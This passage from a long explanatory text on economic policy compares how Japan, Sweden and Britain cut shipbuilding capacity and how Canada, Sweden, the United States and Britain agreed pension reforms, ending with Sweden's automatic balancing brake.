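Shipyards competed for orders in a single world market, so no country could remove the surplus capacity alone, whereas a government that subsidised coal could largely decide how much its own mines produced. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, officially recognised the surplus in its capacity guidelines of May 1976, but it gave nobody the power to tell a country how many docks to close. A separate OECD agreement on shipbuilding aid, the *Revised General Arrangement*, committed governments to report changes in their aid and to answer other members' questions about it.

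### Why each country wanted the others to cut first

Suppose three countries have ten docks each, and the world orders enough ships to fill twenty of them. If the orders are spread evenly across the docks, each country fills 6.7. Now one country closes five of its docks. Four in five of the remaining 25 are busy, so that country drops to four busy docks, while each of the others rises to eight without closing any. If all three had closed a third of their docks, each would have kept its 6.7 docks of work and stopped paying for idle ones.

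Waiting was less attractive for a very large builder. When capacity shrinks, yards don't have to bid as low, and a country with half the market gets about half the benefit. Japan completed 51 per cent of the world's merchant tonnage in 1975 and Britain 3.5 per cent, according to Murphy's history of British shipyard labour. Britain could therefore expect almost all the benefit of its closures to go to foreign yards.

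Each government could also point to the others' subsidies to justify its own. Bentzel, Ekström and Nabseth (1970) noted in their assessment of the Swedish yards' prospects, *Bedömning av den svenska varvsindustrins utvecklingsförutsättningar*, that people in Sweden were already using this argument. In 1982 a British MP asked ministers to match the generous credit that Swedish yards were reportedly offering. The minister refused, saying that British aid already compared "very favourably" with Sweden's (Hansard, 1982).

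Japan made a small concession to European complaints in February 1977, when it decided on measures that included raising export prices by about 5 per cent, according to the Ministry of Transport's *Changes in International Environment and Transport*. A few months earlier, Japanese yards had quoted prices as much as 60 per cent below British ones. A 5 per cent increase would have raised the lowest of those quotes from 40 to 42 per cent of the British price.

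### How Japan shared out the cuts

Limits on working hours did not save the weaker Japanese yards. Twenty-three builders applied for reorganisation under insolvency law in the 1977 fiscal year, according to *Shipbuilding industry urged to improve its structure*, by Japan's Ministry of Transport. In May 1978 Japan passed a law that allowed the government to designate an industry as structurally depressed and draw up a plan for scrapping its surplus capacity.

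According to *Industrial Policy* (1982), a report by the US Congress's audit office, the GAO, an advisory council of academics, labour officials and industry representatives forecast in July 1978 that Japanese yards would build 6.4 million tons of ships in 1985. These tonnages are adjusted for the work different ships require. The yards had capacity for 9.8 million tons, and the council recommended scrapping the difference, about 35 per cent of capacity.

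Small firms argued that the large ones could afford to cut more, while the large ones wanted everyone to suffer equally. The final plan set a higher percentage for the bigger builders:

| Builders | Capacity before (million tons) | Planned cut | Actual cut (million tons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 largest | 5.69 | 40% | 2.24 |
| 17 next largest | 2.89 | 30% | 1.04 |
| 16 medium-sized | 0.79 | 27% | 0.25 |
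| 21 others | 0.40 | 15% | 0.05 |
| All 61 | 9.77 | 35% | 3.58 |

A firm with a single dock could not close a third of it, so the industry also set up an association to buy out whole yards. It bought nine for 36.8 billion yen, or about 75,000 yen per ton of capacity, and these made up roughly a seventh of the total cut. The association borrowed most of the money and repaid it by reselling land and equipment and collecting 1.3 per cent of the price of every new ship. The seven largest builders guaranteed the loans, although they received no government aid for their own cuts.

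The surviving builders compensated those that left through the association, which paid the departing firms first and collected from the survivors afterwards. The departing firms therefore did not have to rely on a promise of later compensation, which the workers in Fernandez and Rodrik's model distrusted.

Builders also could not easily scrap docks they had pledged as security for loans. By late 1981, a new public fund had guaranteed 23 billion yen in loans to depressed industries, including 14.2 billion to shipbuilders.

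The builders also formed a cartel to limit output rather than to share out the scrapping. From August 1979 its members held production to an average of 39 per cent of each firm's peak-year output, and in fiscal 1981 they raised the limit to 51 per cent. Japanese competition law allowed cartels in a recession. Ohata and Kurosawa, in *Policy transfer and its limits*, describe Japan's system for registering cartels as the most institutionalised in the world, so other countries would have found this part of the programme hard to copy.

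Japan both subsidised and shrank its yards. It offered cheap loans to support orders for 3 million gross tons over three years and replaced government ships early. Unlike Swedish and British aid, Japan's came with a fixed total for the cuts, a share of them for each group of firms and a deadline of March 1980.

### Who lost their jobs in Japan

The Japanese yards protected their regular employees much better than their subcontractors' workers. GAO gives union figures:

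| Workers | 1974 | 1977 | 1979 | Change, 1974–79 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yards' own employees | 184,000 | 164,000 | 120,000 | −35% |
| Subcontractors | 90,000 | 52,000 | 42,000 | −53% |
| Related industries | 87,000 | 80,000 | 66,000 | −24% |

By 1977, before the law was passed, subcontractors had lost 42 per cent of their jobs, while the yards' own workforce had shrunk by only 11 per cent. For subcontractors' workers, the 1978 plan mostly provided relief after the jobs had gone.

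Large companies could move regular employees to other divisions. IHI, one of the seven largest builders, retrained some to make jet engines, moved others to nuclear power and lent some to a car plant. It also made early retirement compulsory for workers aged 55 to 59.

The government offered displaced workers more generous unemployment insurance, retraining and job-hunting allowances. Workers could get a card identifying them as displaced only if they had worked in the industry continuously for at least a year. Officials issued about 44,000 cards to shipbuilding workers in fiscal years 1977 to 1979. Between 1976 and 1979, the yards, their subcontractors and related industries lost 97,000 jobs. Many of those without cards had probably retired or transferred, but the one-year rule likely excluded some of the least secure workers.

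Japan began a second round of cuts after those of 1978 to 1980. World launchings fell from 17.2 million gross tons in 1985 to 9.8 million in 1987, and the new round aimed to remove roughly another fifth of Japan's capacity. Under pressure from the government, the builders formed groups to match their capacity to expected orders, and Murphy counts eight large groups at the end of the decade. Employment in the industry fell from 256,000 in 1975 to 89,000 in 1990. The level the council had forecast for 1985 was not a lasting minimum for the industry, but the government and the yards had learned how to negotiate cuts.

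### Sweden's rescue and the closures of 1986

In 1973 Kockums, in Malmö, was the largest shipyard outside Japan, and its managing director saw no upper limit to the size of ships. The yard received no orders in 1974. *From boom to bust* (Karlsson 2017), a history of the yard, notes that the Swedish government had supported the industry's expansion just before the crash.

Two yards in Gothenburg, Eriksberg and Götaverken, were also hurt by the fall of the dollar, because they had given customers credit in dollars and financed it with loans in Swiss francs. The state took over Eriksberg in 1975. That August the government told an inquiry into ship finance to look for better ways of controlling state credit guarantees. Nils-Hugo Hallenborg, who had become managing director of Kockums a few years earlier, was one of those who signed the inquiry's report, Varvskreditutredningen's *Fartygsfinansiering*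 (1975). As with Britain's Plan for Coal, people with a stake in the industry helped advise on its future.

The Swedish government then paid yards to build ships that had no buyers, on condition that they cut their workforces. This gave the yards work but added ships to a market that already had too many, which made new orders less likely. In 1977 the state put most of the industry into a holding company, Svenska Varv, and two years later it took over Kockums at the union's request.

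Parties on both the left and the right supported the rescue. In a 1976–77 motion in the Riksdag, the Swedish parliament, the Social Democrats welcomed the new centre-right government's decision to continue their policy. According to another motion, the yards employed just over 25,000 people, of whom about 20,000 worked in just four cities, Uddevalla, Gothenburg, Landskrona and Malmö. When Svenska Varv announced closures in 1978, protests led the government to postpone them, although the yards kept shrinking.

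Eriksberg closed in 1978, and the Landskrona yard had also closed by July 1984, according to Maritime Reporter (1984). Production at Uddevalla ended in 1986, and that year the Swedish government decided to end merchant shipbuilding at Kockums, which had gone more than two years without an order. Time reported that the industry minister put total support for shipbuilding over the previous decade at $4.7 billion.

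Kockums used some of this time well. When it gave 900 employees notice in 1978, the union persuaded it to rely on voluntary departures instead. After negotiations in December 1980 it opened a retraining department, and in 1981 it added an early-retirement scheme. The workforce fell from about 5,700 in the mid-1970s to 2,850 in 1985. Karlsson reports that most of those who lost their jobs in the final closure avoided unemployment, but young people in Malmö found it harder to get a first job, as had happened in Limburg.

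The search for replacement employers was less successful. The government subsidised car plants at both former yards, much as the Dutch had brought DAF to Born, but this left Malmö and Uddevalla dependent on another cyclical export industry. Saab's Malmö plant opened in 1989 and closed in 1991. Volvo's Uddevalla plant opened at about the same time and closed in 1993.

### Britain before and after nationalisation

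British yards were in trouble long before the oil crisis. Their share of world launchings fell from 57 per cent in 1947 to 10 per cent in 1964. In March 1966 a committee under Reay Geddes, the chairman of a rubber company, recommended merging the yards on each river so that they could specialise and share costs. A new public board offered grants and loans for mergers. The committee wanted to make the industry competitive and had no plan for winding down the yards that could not compete.

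One of the merged groups, Upper Clyde Shipbuilders in Glasgow, ran out of money in June 1971. The Conservative government had promised not to rescue "lame ducks", and it refused the 5 to 6 million pounds the company requested. A group of advisers then proposed keeping only two yards, which would probably have eliminated up to 6,500 jobs. Workers occupied the yards and kept building ships. In 1972 the government agreed to put 35 million pounds over five years into a successor company, and an American firm took over a third yard to build oil rigs. Other yards could reasonably conclude that a large enough protest would bring public money.

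Public guarantees also attracted weak customers. In 1973 the shipping company Maritime Fruit Carriers ordered tankers worth about £300 million, far more than its assets, with the help of British subsidies. When it failed in 1976, its orders made up 35 per cent of British yards' order book. The order book in 1975 had therefore made the industry look much safer than it was.

In 1974 Labour promised to nationalise the yards, but disputes in Parliament delayed the takeover until July 1977. In the meantime, private owners were reluctant to invest in companies they expected to lose. The new state company, British Shipbuilders, began with about 86,600 employees, including those in warship and repair yards. It lost 108 million pounds in its first nine months, even after subsidies.

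The government set up an Intervention Fund to cover part of the gap between British and Asian prices. Its best-known deal was Poland's order for 24 ships, which needed a subsidy of up to 28 million pounds. Nearly half the engines were to come from Poland. British Shipbuilders hoped to survive until orders recovered in the early 1980s. The European Commission approved aid on the same assumption, but also reduced capacity in case orders did not recover. The historian Bo Stråth called the two policies incompatible.

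The closures caused much less conflict than the pit closures of the 1980s. In August 1979 the unions accepted about 6,000 job losses in return for a promise of no compulsory redundancies, and a 1978 law provided special redundancy pay. But in 1981 the company closed its Dundee yard with compulsory redundancies, after 145 workers had occupied it. By the end of 1982 it had closed half its merchant shipbuilding capacity. The Thatcher government then sold the warship yards, and the last large merchant yards, in Sunderland, had closed by 1989. The town received European aid on condition that the sites never be used for shipbuilding again.

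### What a year of work cost

Carlsson's *Industrial Subsidies in Sweden* (1982) calculated that the state paid the Swedish yards 9.1 billion kronor between 1977 and 1979, or 282,000 kronor per employee. That is 94,000 kronor per job-year, or about 23,000 dollars at Carlsson's exchange rate. The table's British estimates, and its Swedish estimates for longer periods, assume that employment fell steadily between the years for which Murphy gives figures.

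| Case | Public support | Approximate job-years | Support per job-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden, 1977–79 | 9.1 billion kronor | 97,000 | $23,000 |
| Sweden, decade to 1985 | $4.7 billion | 127,500 | $37,000 |
| Britain, 1977–89, all British Shipbuilders staff | Over £2 billion | 595,000 | £3,400 |
| Britain, 1977–89, builders of new ships only | Over £2 billion | 307,000 | £6,500 |

The Swedish figure for the whole decade is probably too high, because Murphy's job counts are narrower than Carlsson's. Even so, Sweden paid far more per job than Britain. At two dollars to the pound, a generous rate for most of the period, the higher British estimate comes to 13,000 dollars. A comparable calculation isn't possible for Japan, because much of its support took the form of loans, guarantees and government orders.

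Between 1977 and 1979 Swedish support amounted to 120 per cent of the yards' wage bill, so the state would have spent a sixth less by paying every worker full wages to stay at home. In 1978 and 1979 the subsidies exceeded the value that the yards added, which means the steel and engines were worth more than the ships built from them.

The Swedish record looks somewhat better for two reasons. Some of the money was lent, although the state often turned soft loans into grants. The subsidies also supported suppliers. Kockums alone had about 1,000 subcontractors in its region, and the most important of them employed 9,000 people.

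To find out what the delay achieved, Carlsson simulated the Swedish economy from 1976 to 1994 with a model based on data from about 140 real firms. Without aid, the model's shipyards closed almost at once and unemployment rose sharply for a few years. Within about two years, new jobs elsewhere in manufacturing replaced roughly a third of those lost. With aid, the yards survived until the subsidies ran out in 1983–84, and unemployment rose then. While the subsidies lasted, other firms had to offer higher wages to attract workers, which reduced their profits and their incentive to expand.

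In the model, rescuing particular firms did little long-run harm compared with doing nothing, but it worked much less well than spending the same money on a wage subsidy for all manufacturers. According to *The Swedish industrial support program of the 1970s revisited*, postponing the job losses led to a significant loss of output over 15 years. The simulation may overstate how well the rescue worked, because it did not let shipyards bargain for more money, as real ones could.

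The delay in closing Kockums still helped its workers. Those near retirement could leave with an income, and others had several years to look for work. But the government could have offered the same support and published a closing date, so that workers knew how long they had. In Britain, redundancy pay made leaving easier, but the company spent much of the delay waiting for customers.

### The hope that orders would recover

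The best argument for subsidies was that shipbuilding is cyclical and its skills are hard to rebuild. A yard that closes in a slump loses its teams of welders, designers and planners, and cannot easily reopen when orders return. Even Drewry, which thought subsidies harmful in the long run, accepted that they might be justified briefly on social and political grounds.

Orders recovered somewhat, roughly when British Shipbuilders had hoped they would, but other countries' yards won the work. World launchings rose from 11.8 million gross tons in 1979 to 17.7 million in 1984, about half the 1975 peak. Britain launched only 191,000 tons in 1984, less than in 1980, and 46,000 in 1987.

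South Korea was the main new competitor. It did not belong to the OECD at the time, so the 1976 guidelines did not apply to it. In the 1970s it planned to raise its output to 9 million gross tons by 1985. It fell far short, but its launchings grew from 0.6 million tons in 1976 to 2.75 million in 1985. British firms had helped, including the Clyde shipbuilder Scott Lithgow, which supplied training and drawings for Hyundai's first large yard. When European governments closed docks to reduce the world surplus, they were partly making room for Korean ones.

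Better working methods could not make up for the advantage that low wages and state support gave Korean yards. In 1977 Swedish shipyard workers were the most productive in the world, 3.7 times as productive as British ones, yet Sweden gave up merchant shipbuilding before Britain did. But by mid-1988 the four largest Korean yards had reportedly run up debts of 4.5 billion dollars, and the Korean industry had lost almost a third of its workers in four years. Barwick, Kalouptsidi and Zahur (2024) conclude in *Industrial Policy* that national shipbuilding programmes have had mixed success, especially when judged by their effect on welfare.

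Japan's experience suggests that a country could cut shipbuilding capacity without giving up the market. Its share of world completions rose from 33 per cent in 1979 to 47 per cent in 1980, just as it finished scrapping docks. Subsidised orders probably account for part of the rise, and Japan already had lower costs than its European rivals. By 2024, however, its share had fallen to around 11 per cent, behind China and South Korea, according to the OECD's *Peer Review of the Japanese Shipbuilding Industry 2026* (2026).

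A much larger boom eventually came, but the OECD dates its peak to 2008–2011. Keeping one Swedish job from 1977 until 2008 at the subsidy rate of the late 1970s would have cost about 2.9 million kronor before inflation, and most of the original workers would have retired by then. The skills that survived were mainly naval. Kockums kept building submarines, and British yards still build warships for a government that prefers to buy them at home. British Shipbuilders' specialist warship yards had been its only substantial source of profit, so preserving their skills did not require subsidising tankers and cargo ships.

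## Reaching agreement on pension changes decades ahead

A shipyard's future depended on foreign orders and foreign subsidies. A national pension system collects and spends most of its money inside one country, so a government can in principle solve the whole problem at home, but every solution takes something from people who vote. The earlier equation for a pay-as-you-go system can be written as a product of two ratios:

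contribution rate = (pensioners ÷ workers) × (average pension ÷ average wage).

Suppose the average pension is 40 per cent of the average wage. The contribution rate is then 10 per cent if there is one pensioner for every four workers, and doubles to 20 per cent if there is one for every two.

A government could keep the rate at 10 per cent by halving the average pension to 20 per cent of the average wage. It could also make people work longer. If everyone works from 20 to 65 and then draws a pension for 22.5 years, and all age groups are the same size, there is one pensioner for every two workers. To get back to one for every four through later retirement alone, the government would have to raise the pension age to 74. A mixture of later retirement, a lower pension and a higher rate is easier to bear. With retirement at 68 and a pension of 36 per cent of the average wage, the rate would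 be 14.6 per cent.

Higher contributions fall on workers and employers, lower pensions on retirees, and later retirement on people in their sixties, especially those in heavy manual jobs. Canada, Sweden, the United States and Britain each found a way to divide these losses, though the Americans did so only when their fund was about to run out of money.

### Canada's deal of 1997

The Canada Pension Plan pays earnings-related pensions to workers in every province except Quebec, which runs a similar plan. Employees and employers each pay half the contribution. In 1995, the chief actuary warned that the plan's reserve, worth about two years of benefits, would run out by 2015, and that contributions for future workers would have to reach 14.2 per cent of their covered earnings.

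The federal and provincial governments held public hearings in 1996. In February 1997 the federal government and eight of the ten provinces agreed to raise the contribution rate from 5.6 per cent in 1996 to 9.9 per cent by 2003. For an employee earning 30,000 dollars, who paid nothing on the first 3,500, the full increase came to about 570 dollars a year, and the employer's contribution rose by the same amount. The deal also trimmed future benefits, for instance by tightening the rules for disability pensions, but left existing pensions unchanged.

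A 9.9 per cent rate could replace a 14.2 per cent rate mainly because workers would start paying it early. For some years the plan would collect more than it paid out, and a new investment board would put the surplus into shares and bonds. The returns would later cover part of the cost of pensions.

The decision lag was two years (1995 to 1997), and the notice was 18 years (1997 to 2015), measured to the date when the fund would have run out. Contributors had far less warning, because the first contribution increase applied to 1997 itself.

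Under the law published by Justice Canada, any major change to the Canada Pension Plan needs the consent of at least two-thirds of the provinces (seven of the ten), with at least two-thirds of the population. British Columbia and Saskatchewan refused to join the deal, but they had only about a sixth of Canada's people, so they could not stop it. Ontario, with more than a third, could have blocked it alone.

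The provinces also had their own reasons to agree. The plan had lent them most of its reserve on easy terms, and they would have had to repay it as the fund shrank. Neither level of government could change the plan alone, so neither could easily blame the other. This fits Jacobs's argument that obstacles to shifting a cost can make politicians more willing to face it.

Canada had advantages over other countries. Even at 9.9 per cent, its contribution rate was below the 12.4 per cent that American workers and employers already paid for Social Security. The ageing population was also not the only motive for reform. *Pension Reform in Canada*, a law journal article, describes budget pressures as far more immediate than demographic ones.

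### Sweden's party working group

Sweden's old pension formula used a worker's best 15 years of earnings and gave a full pension after 30 years of work. Pensions then rose with prices. If wages grew quickly, pensions shrank relative to wages and the system was affordable, but if wages stagnated, pensions rose relative to wages just as the population was ageing. A commission that sat from 1984 to 1990 and included unions and employers described this problem but did not agree on a replacement.

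In November 1991 Sweden's new centre-right government set up a smaller group. Bo Könberg, the Liberal minister for social insurance, chaired it, and all seven parties in parliament had members. Unions, employers and pensioners' organisations had no seats, although Swedish commissions traditionally included them. They could comment on proposals but not bargain over them.

The group presented its plan early in 1994, and parliament adopted the principles that June. Pensions would depend on lifetime earnings, economic growth and life expectancy. Five parties with 88 per cent of the seats supported the plan. The Left Party and the populist New Democracy did not join them.

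Under the agreement, the centre-right parties got individual investment accounts, while the Social Democrats kept a large compulsory public system with a guaranteed minimum pension. When the Social Democrats won the election in September 1994, they inherited a reform they had helped to write. Many of their members objected to it in an internal consultation, but the leadership stuck to the agreement.

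The five parties spent four more years working out the details, and parliament passed the main law in June 1998. The law set contributions at 18.5 per cent of pensionable earnings, with 16 percentage points to pay current pensions and 2.5 for the investment accounts. Because the rate is fixed, pensions have to adjust as the population ages, partly through a balancing formula that can slow their growth.

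White-collar workers whose pay rose steeply late in their careers stood to lose from the change, while manual workers with long careers and flat pay could gain. The law phased in the new formula by year of birth. People born before 1938 stayed entirely in the old system. Those born in 1938 got 20 percent of their pension from the new system, and the share rose by five percentage points for each later birth year, reaching 100 percent for people born in 1954 or later. The oldest workers to get only the new pension were about 44 when the law passed.

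### The United States in 1983 and now

At the end of 1981 President Reagan set up a commission on Social Security under the economist Alan Greenspan. Reagan, the Republican leader of the Senate and the Democratic speaker of the House each chose five of its 15 members. By their deadline at the end of 1982, the members had agreed on the size of the shortfall but not on how to fill it. In January 1983 a few of them reached a deal in private talks with White House aides.

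Reagan signed the law in April 1983. Without it, the retirement fund could not have paid full benefits on time from that July. The law delayed a cost-of-living increase by six months, brought forward payroll tax increases, taxed the benefits of better-off pensioners and added newly hired federal employees to the system.

Those measures did not quite close the long-term gap, and Congress decided itself how to close the rest. The House chose to raise the retirement age from 65 to 67 rather than schedule another payroll tax increase for 2010. The change began with people born in 1938, who were about 45 when the law passed and could first claim a pension in 2000. The full increase applies to everyone born from 1960 onwards, the oldest of whom will turn 67 in 2027. The fund had about three months left when Congress acted, but the workers affected had at least 17 years to prepare.

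The retirement fund is running out again. The Social Security Administration's *2026 OASDI Trustees Report* (2026) projects that the fund can pay full benefits until 2032, after which its income would cover 78 per cent of them. Someone with a pension of 2,000 dollars a month would lose about 440 dollars. The Fiscal Times' *Social Security Trust Fund Depletion Date Moved Up to 2032* (2026) puts the date in the fourth quarter, three months earlier than the previous year's forecast. If Congress let the retirement and disability funds share their reserves, the combined reserves would last until 2034.

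Most of the coming rise in Social Security's costs comes from the fall in the number of workers per beneficiary. The American Academy of Actuaries (2026) puts that number at about 2.6 now and 1.9 in 2075. The Social Security Administration puts the programme's cost at 15.37 per cent of taxable pay in 2026. If benefits stayed at their current level relative to wages, the fall in workers per beneficiary alone would raise the cost to 21 per cent, close to the trustees' projected peak of 20.45 per cent in 2085.

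Congress has known about the gap since at least the mid-1990s, when the trustees expected the combined funds to run out around 2030. Costs have exceeded non-interest income since 2010, but few voters have noticed, because interest and then the reserves have covered the difference. The reserves peaked at $2.91 trillion in 2020, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Social Security* (2026). Until the reserves run out, pensions will be paid in full even if Congress does nothing.

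A reform also needs votes from both parties. The Senate's fast-track procedure for budget bills excludes changes to Social Security, so a bill usually needs 60 of 100 votes. Most Republicans oppose higher taxes and most Democrats oppose benefit cuts, and each side can hope the other will give way as 2032 approaches. When the disability fund ran low in the past, Congress let one fund borrow from another or diverted payroll tax to it, according to the National Committee to Preserve Social Security and Medicare's *Highlights of the 2026 Report* (2026). Members may expect to postpone a decision that way again, although merging the funds would now give them only about two more years.

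Delay has made the task harder. The Greenspan commission had to close a 75-year gap of about 1.8 per cent of taxable pay. The gap is now 4.42 per cent, up from 3.82 per cent a year earlier. The trustees attribute that increase mainly to a lower assumed birth rate, but Congress added to it in 2025 by cutting taxes on pensioners' income. Part of the revenue from those taxes goes to the funds.

Another commission would not necessarily produce an agreement. In 2001 President George W. Bush appointed one whose members all favoured personal investment accounts. It proposed such accounts, as Bush had asked, but Congress never adopted them. The commission's Democratic members could not commit their party's leaders to a deal.

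### Britain's Pensions Commission, 2002–2006

Britain had a different problem from the other three countries. Its state pension rose only with prices, so it was cheap but falling further behind wages, and employers were closing their own schemes. In late 2002 Tony Blair's government appointed Adair Turner, a former head of the main employers' federation, to chair a commission. The other members were Jeannie Drake, a trade unionist, and John Hills, an academic.

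The Treasury kept the state pension out of the commission's remit. The commissioners got round this by securing permission to study how the state pension affected private saving. Their final report was not due until after the 2005 election, which some people at the time saw as a way of shelving the issue. *Pensions Commission policy reunion* (2010), the Institute for Government's record of a seminar at which participants looked back, describes the long timetable as an advantage.

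The commissioners had broadly agreed on their recommendations by the summer of 2004 but held them back. Their first report, published that October, contained only evidence, which they discussed with interest groups in seminars before proposing anything. They estimated that 54 per cent of private-sector workers would have no pension beyond the state pension. They attributed this to many separate decisions over the years and blamed nobody in particular.

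They found that a pension for the staff of a small firm carried annual charges of 1.5 to 2 per cent of the money saved, compared with 0.1 per cent in the multinational Unilever's scheme. If each pound stays invested for 20 years on average, the small firm's charges take 26 to 33 per cent of it and Unilever's take 2 per cent. Anyone who accepted those figures would struggle to argue that better advertising would persuade small firms' workers to save.

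In November 2005 the commission proposed enrolling workers automatically in a cheap national scheme unless they opted out. The plan required employers to pay more through compulsory contributions, unions to accept a rise in the pension age to 68, and the Treasury to find money for linking the state pension to earnings again. The commission also held "Pension Days" around the country for about 300 members of the public at a time. Beforehand, 80 per cent of them doubted the need for a higher pension age, but according to the participants' account they had changed their minds by the evening. The organisers chose the options and the evidence, so this does not show how the public would have voted.

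Parliament passed the main laws in 2007 and 2008. They were to raise the pension age from 65 to 68 between 2024 and 2046 and begin automatic enrolment in 2012. The coalition of Conservatives and Liberal Democrats that took office in 2010 went ahead with enrolment. The share of eligible employees saving in a workplace pension rose from 55 per cent in 2012 to 89 per cent, according to the government press release *Britain is undersaving for retirement warns Pensions Commission*.

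The coalition continued the pension reform that the parties had agreed, but did not keep to its timetable for the pension age. In October 2010 it decided to raise the age to 66 by 2020 and to speed up an earlier plan to bring women's pension age into line with men's. The faster rise for women began in April 2016, so the first women affected had five and a half years' notice.

### The commission revived in 2025

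In July 2025 another Labour government revived the commission. Drake returned, joined by the businessman Ian Cheshire and the academic Nick Pearce. Like the first commission, they began with the evidence. The Second Pensions Commission's interim report, *Pensions 2050* (May 2026), estimates that 15 million people of working age are saving too little to keep up their standard of living in retirement. Only 4 per cent of people who earn solely from self-employment save in a pension.

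As of early December 2026, the commission had not published its recommendations. Professional Pensions' *Adequacy in the spotlight ahead of second Pensions Commission report* (2026) quotes Drake as promising a system that also suits people with irregular working lives. The commissioners gave evidence to MPs on 25 November. According to pensions analyst David Robbins's account in Tapper's *No pensions pick-‘n’-mix?* (2026), they expect to publish in February and have signalled that employers will pay most of any increase in contributions. Business groups wanted increases to depend on the state of the economy, but the commissioners rejected this because the population will age whether or not the economy grows.

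The government has ruled out raising contributions before the next election. This gives employers notice but leaves the decision to a government that may not feel bound by it. Robbins points out that chancellors slowed the original enrolment timetable after the financial crisis, which saved the state money on tax relief for contributions. Berry (2026) warns in *The government's pension reform agenda* that higher minimum contributions could lead to job losses and damage the consensus behind automatic enrolment.

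That consensus no longer covers the state pension. Since 2011 Britain has had a "triple lock", which raises the pension each year by the highest of inflation, earnings growth or 2.5 per cent. If prices rise by 3 per cent and wages by 1 per cent, the pension rises by about 2 per cent relative to wages, and it keeps that gain when wages recover. Under the lock, the ratio of the pension to wages can therefore rise but never fall.

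In September 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, announced that from April 2030 the pension would still rise by at least inflation or 2.5 per cent, but would no longer pull permanently ahead of earnings. *The Future of the Triple Lock*, by the pensions minister (Bell, 2026), puts the saving at £15 billion a year by 2040 and £50 billion by 2050. Miller (2026) welcomed the change in *How will the new triple lock work*, written for the Institute for Fiscal Studies. The Conservatives and Reform UK promised to keep the existing lock (Self, 2026, *Conservatives and Reform reiterate support for pensions triple lock*), although two prominent former Conservative ministers had criticised it that year.

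Burnham announced the cut, which was meant to help pay for social care, at a party conference before the commission had reported. The first commission had offered unions a pension that rose with earnings in return for accepting a later pension age. Burnham offered pensioners better care but did not first get agreement from the parties that might replace his government.

### Losers and democratic consent

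| Reform | Who made the deal | Main losers | What they got in return | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada, 1997 | Federal government and eight provinces | Workers and employers | A lower rate later than the forecast 14.2 per cent | Almost none for the first increase |
| Sweden, 1998 | Five parties | People with short careers or steeply rising pay | A gradual change by year of birth and a guaranteed minimum | About 5 years for those born in 1938, 21 for those born in 1954 |
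| United States, 1983 | Leaders of both parties | Future retirees and better-off pensioners | A solvent fund | 17 years or more for the retirement age, months for the delayed increase |
| Britain, 2007–2008 | A commission, then the government with opposition support | Employers and future retirees | A more generous state pension and the right to opt out of saving | 17 years for the pension age, 4 for enrolment |

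Reaching agreement does not seem to require every interest group to take part in the negotiations. Sweden excluded unions and employers and still reached agreement, as did Britain, which invited them to participate. In all four countries, however, the deal had support from politicians of more than one party, including people who could otherwise have blocked or reversed it. Bush's commission lacked that support, and its proposals were not adopted.

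The people who lost most from later retirement had little say in it. In the United States, the higher retirement age adopted in 1983 affected nobody then over about 45, which made it easier to pass. This probably both gave younger workers fair notice and shifted the cost to them while they were not paying attention, since a 23-year-old had 44 years to adjust but no organisation to bargain on their behalf.

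A more general objection is that when the main parties settle a question among themselves, voters can no longer choose between them on it. For *Statecraft and incremental change*, Massala and Pearce (2022) interviewed 30 people who played key roles in the British reforms. They attribute the success largely to a small coalition of politicians and experts who kept pensions out of electoral competition, but they consider it a drawback that this shut out alternative reforms. Pearce is now a member of the revived commission.

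The objection is most serious for Sweden. Parliament adopted the principles three months before an election, and voters who opposed them could turn only to small parties. The Social Democrats consulted their members after the leadership had committed itself. Canada did better because it held hearings before the agreement and a general election in June 1997, between the agreement and the law. Britain's commissioners published their evidence more than a year before their proposals, which gave opponents time to dispute it.

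Long notice can give voters back some of the choice that a private agreement takes away. Britain held four general elections between the 2007 law and the first planned rise in the pension age, and any of the governments elected could have repealed the law. Long notice protects people only if later governments keep to the dates, which did not happen for the women affected by the 2010 decision.

Open disagreement gives voters a clearer choice but makes retirement harder to plan. Britain must hold its next general election by August 2029, before Burnham's change to the triple lock takes effect, so voters can reject the change first. Until then, a 60-year-old cannot know which rule will set their pension.

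## Writing pension rules that adjust without a new vote

A government that passes a pension reform can't be sure that its successors will keep it, or that the forecasts behind it are right. One answer is an *automatic adjustment rule*, a law that changes benefits, contributions or the pension age by formula, without a new vote. The first such rules protected pensioners. Denmark tied pensions to prices in 1933, and the Netherlands tied them to wages in 1956. More recent rules mostly protect the system's finances as the population ages.

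Without an adjustment formula, a pension deficit grows while politicians do nothing, and anyone who wants to close it has to ask voters for sacrifices. A formula makes the correction automatic, so anyone who wants to stop it has to explain how else to pay for pensions. De Tavernier and Boulhol, who surveyed these rules for the OECD in 2021, see this reversal as an important political advantage. A formula could also shorten a war of attrition like the one Alesina and Drazen modelled, because it imposes a settlement.

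A formula also works better than a fixed timetable when forecasts are wrong. In 1994 United Nations demographers expected the fertility rate in OECD countries to average 2.01 children per woman in 2025. By 2024 they had lowered the estimate to 1.46, according to the OECD's *Recent pension reforms*. A timetable based on the 1994 figures would need a new law, while a formula tied to the number of contributors would adjust as the shortfall in contributors appeared.

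The simplest formulas link the pension age to life expectancy. If people work for 45 years and draw a pension for 22.5, and life expectancy then rises by three years, raising the pension age by two-thirds of the gain means they work for 47 years and draw a pension for 23.5. The ratio of work to retirement stays at two to one. If the pension age rises by the full three years, they work all three extra years. Neither link makes up for a fall in the number of workers. Doing that requires a rule that responds to the size of the workforce or to the system's finances.

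### Sweden's brake

Sweden's balancing formula depends on a ratio that the pensions agency calculates each year:

balance ratio = (contribution asset + buffer fund) ÷ pension liability.

The contribution asset is an estimate of what future contributions are worth to the system. It is roughly a year's contributions multiplied by the average time between paying a contribution and drawing the pension it earns, which is about 30 years. The buffer fund is money from past contributions that the system has invested. The pension liability is everything the system has promised so far to pensioners and workers. The system records workers' contributions in individual accounts, but these accounts hold no money.

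Suppose contributions are 300 billion kronor a year, so the contribution asset is 9,000 billion. If the buffer fund holds 800 billion and the liability is 10,000 billion, the ratio of assets to liabilities is 0.98. Because this is below 1, a mechanism called the brake reduces indexation.

Normally the workers' accounts grow with average wages. Pensions in payment grow about 1.6 percentage points more slowly, because the starting pension already includes that much future growth. If wages rise by 3 per cent, a monthly pension of 10,000 kronor becomes

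- without the brake, 10,000 × 1.03 ÷ 1.016 = 10,138 kronor;
- with the brake, 10,000 × 1.03 × 0.98 ÷ 1.016 = 9,935 kronor.

The pension falls even though wages have risen. Workers lose too, because their accounts grow by 0.9 per cent instead of 3 per cent. When the ratio recovers, faster indexation brings pensions and accounts back to the level they would have reached without the brake, but pensioners do not get back the money they missed in the meantime.

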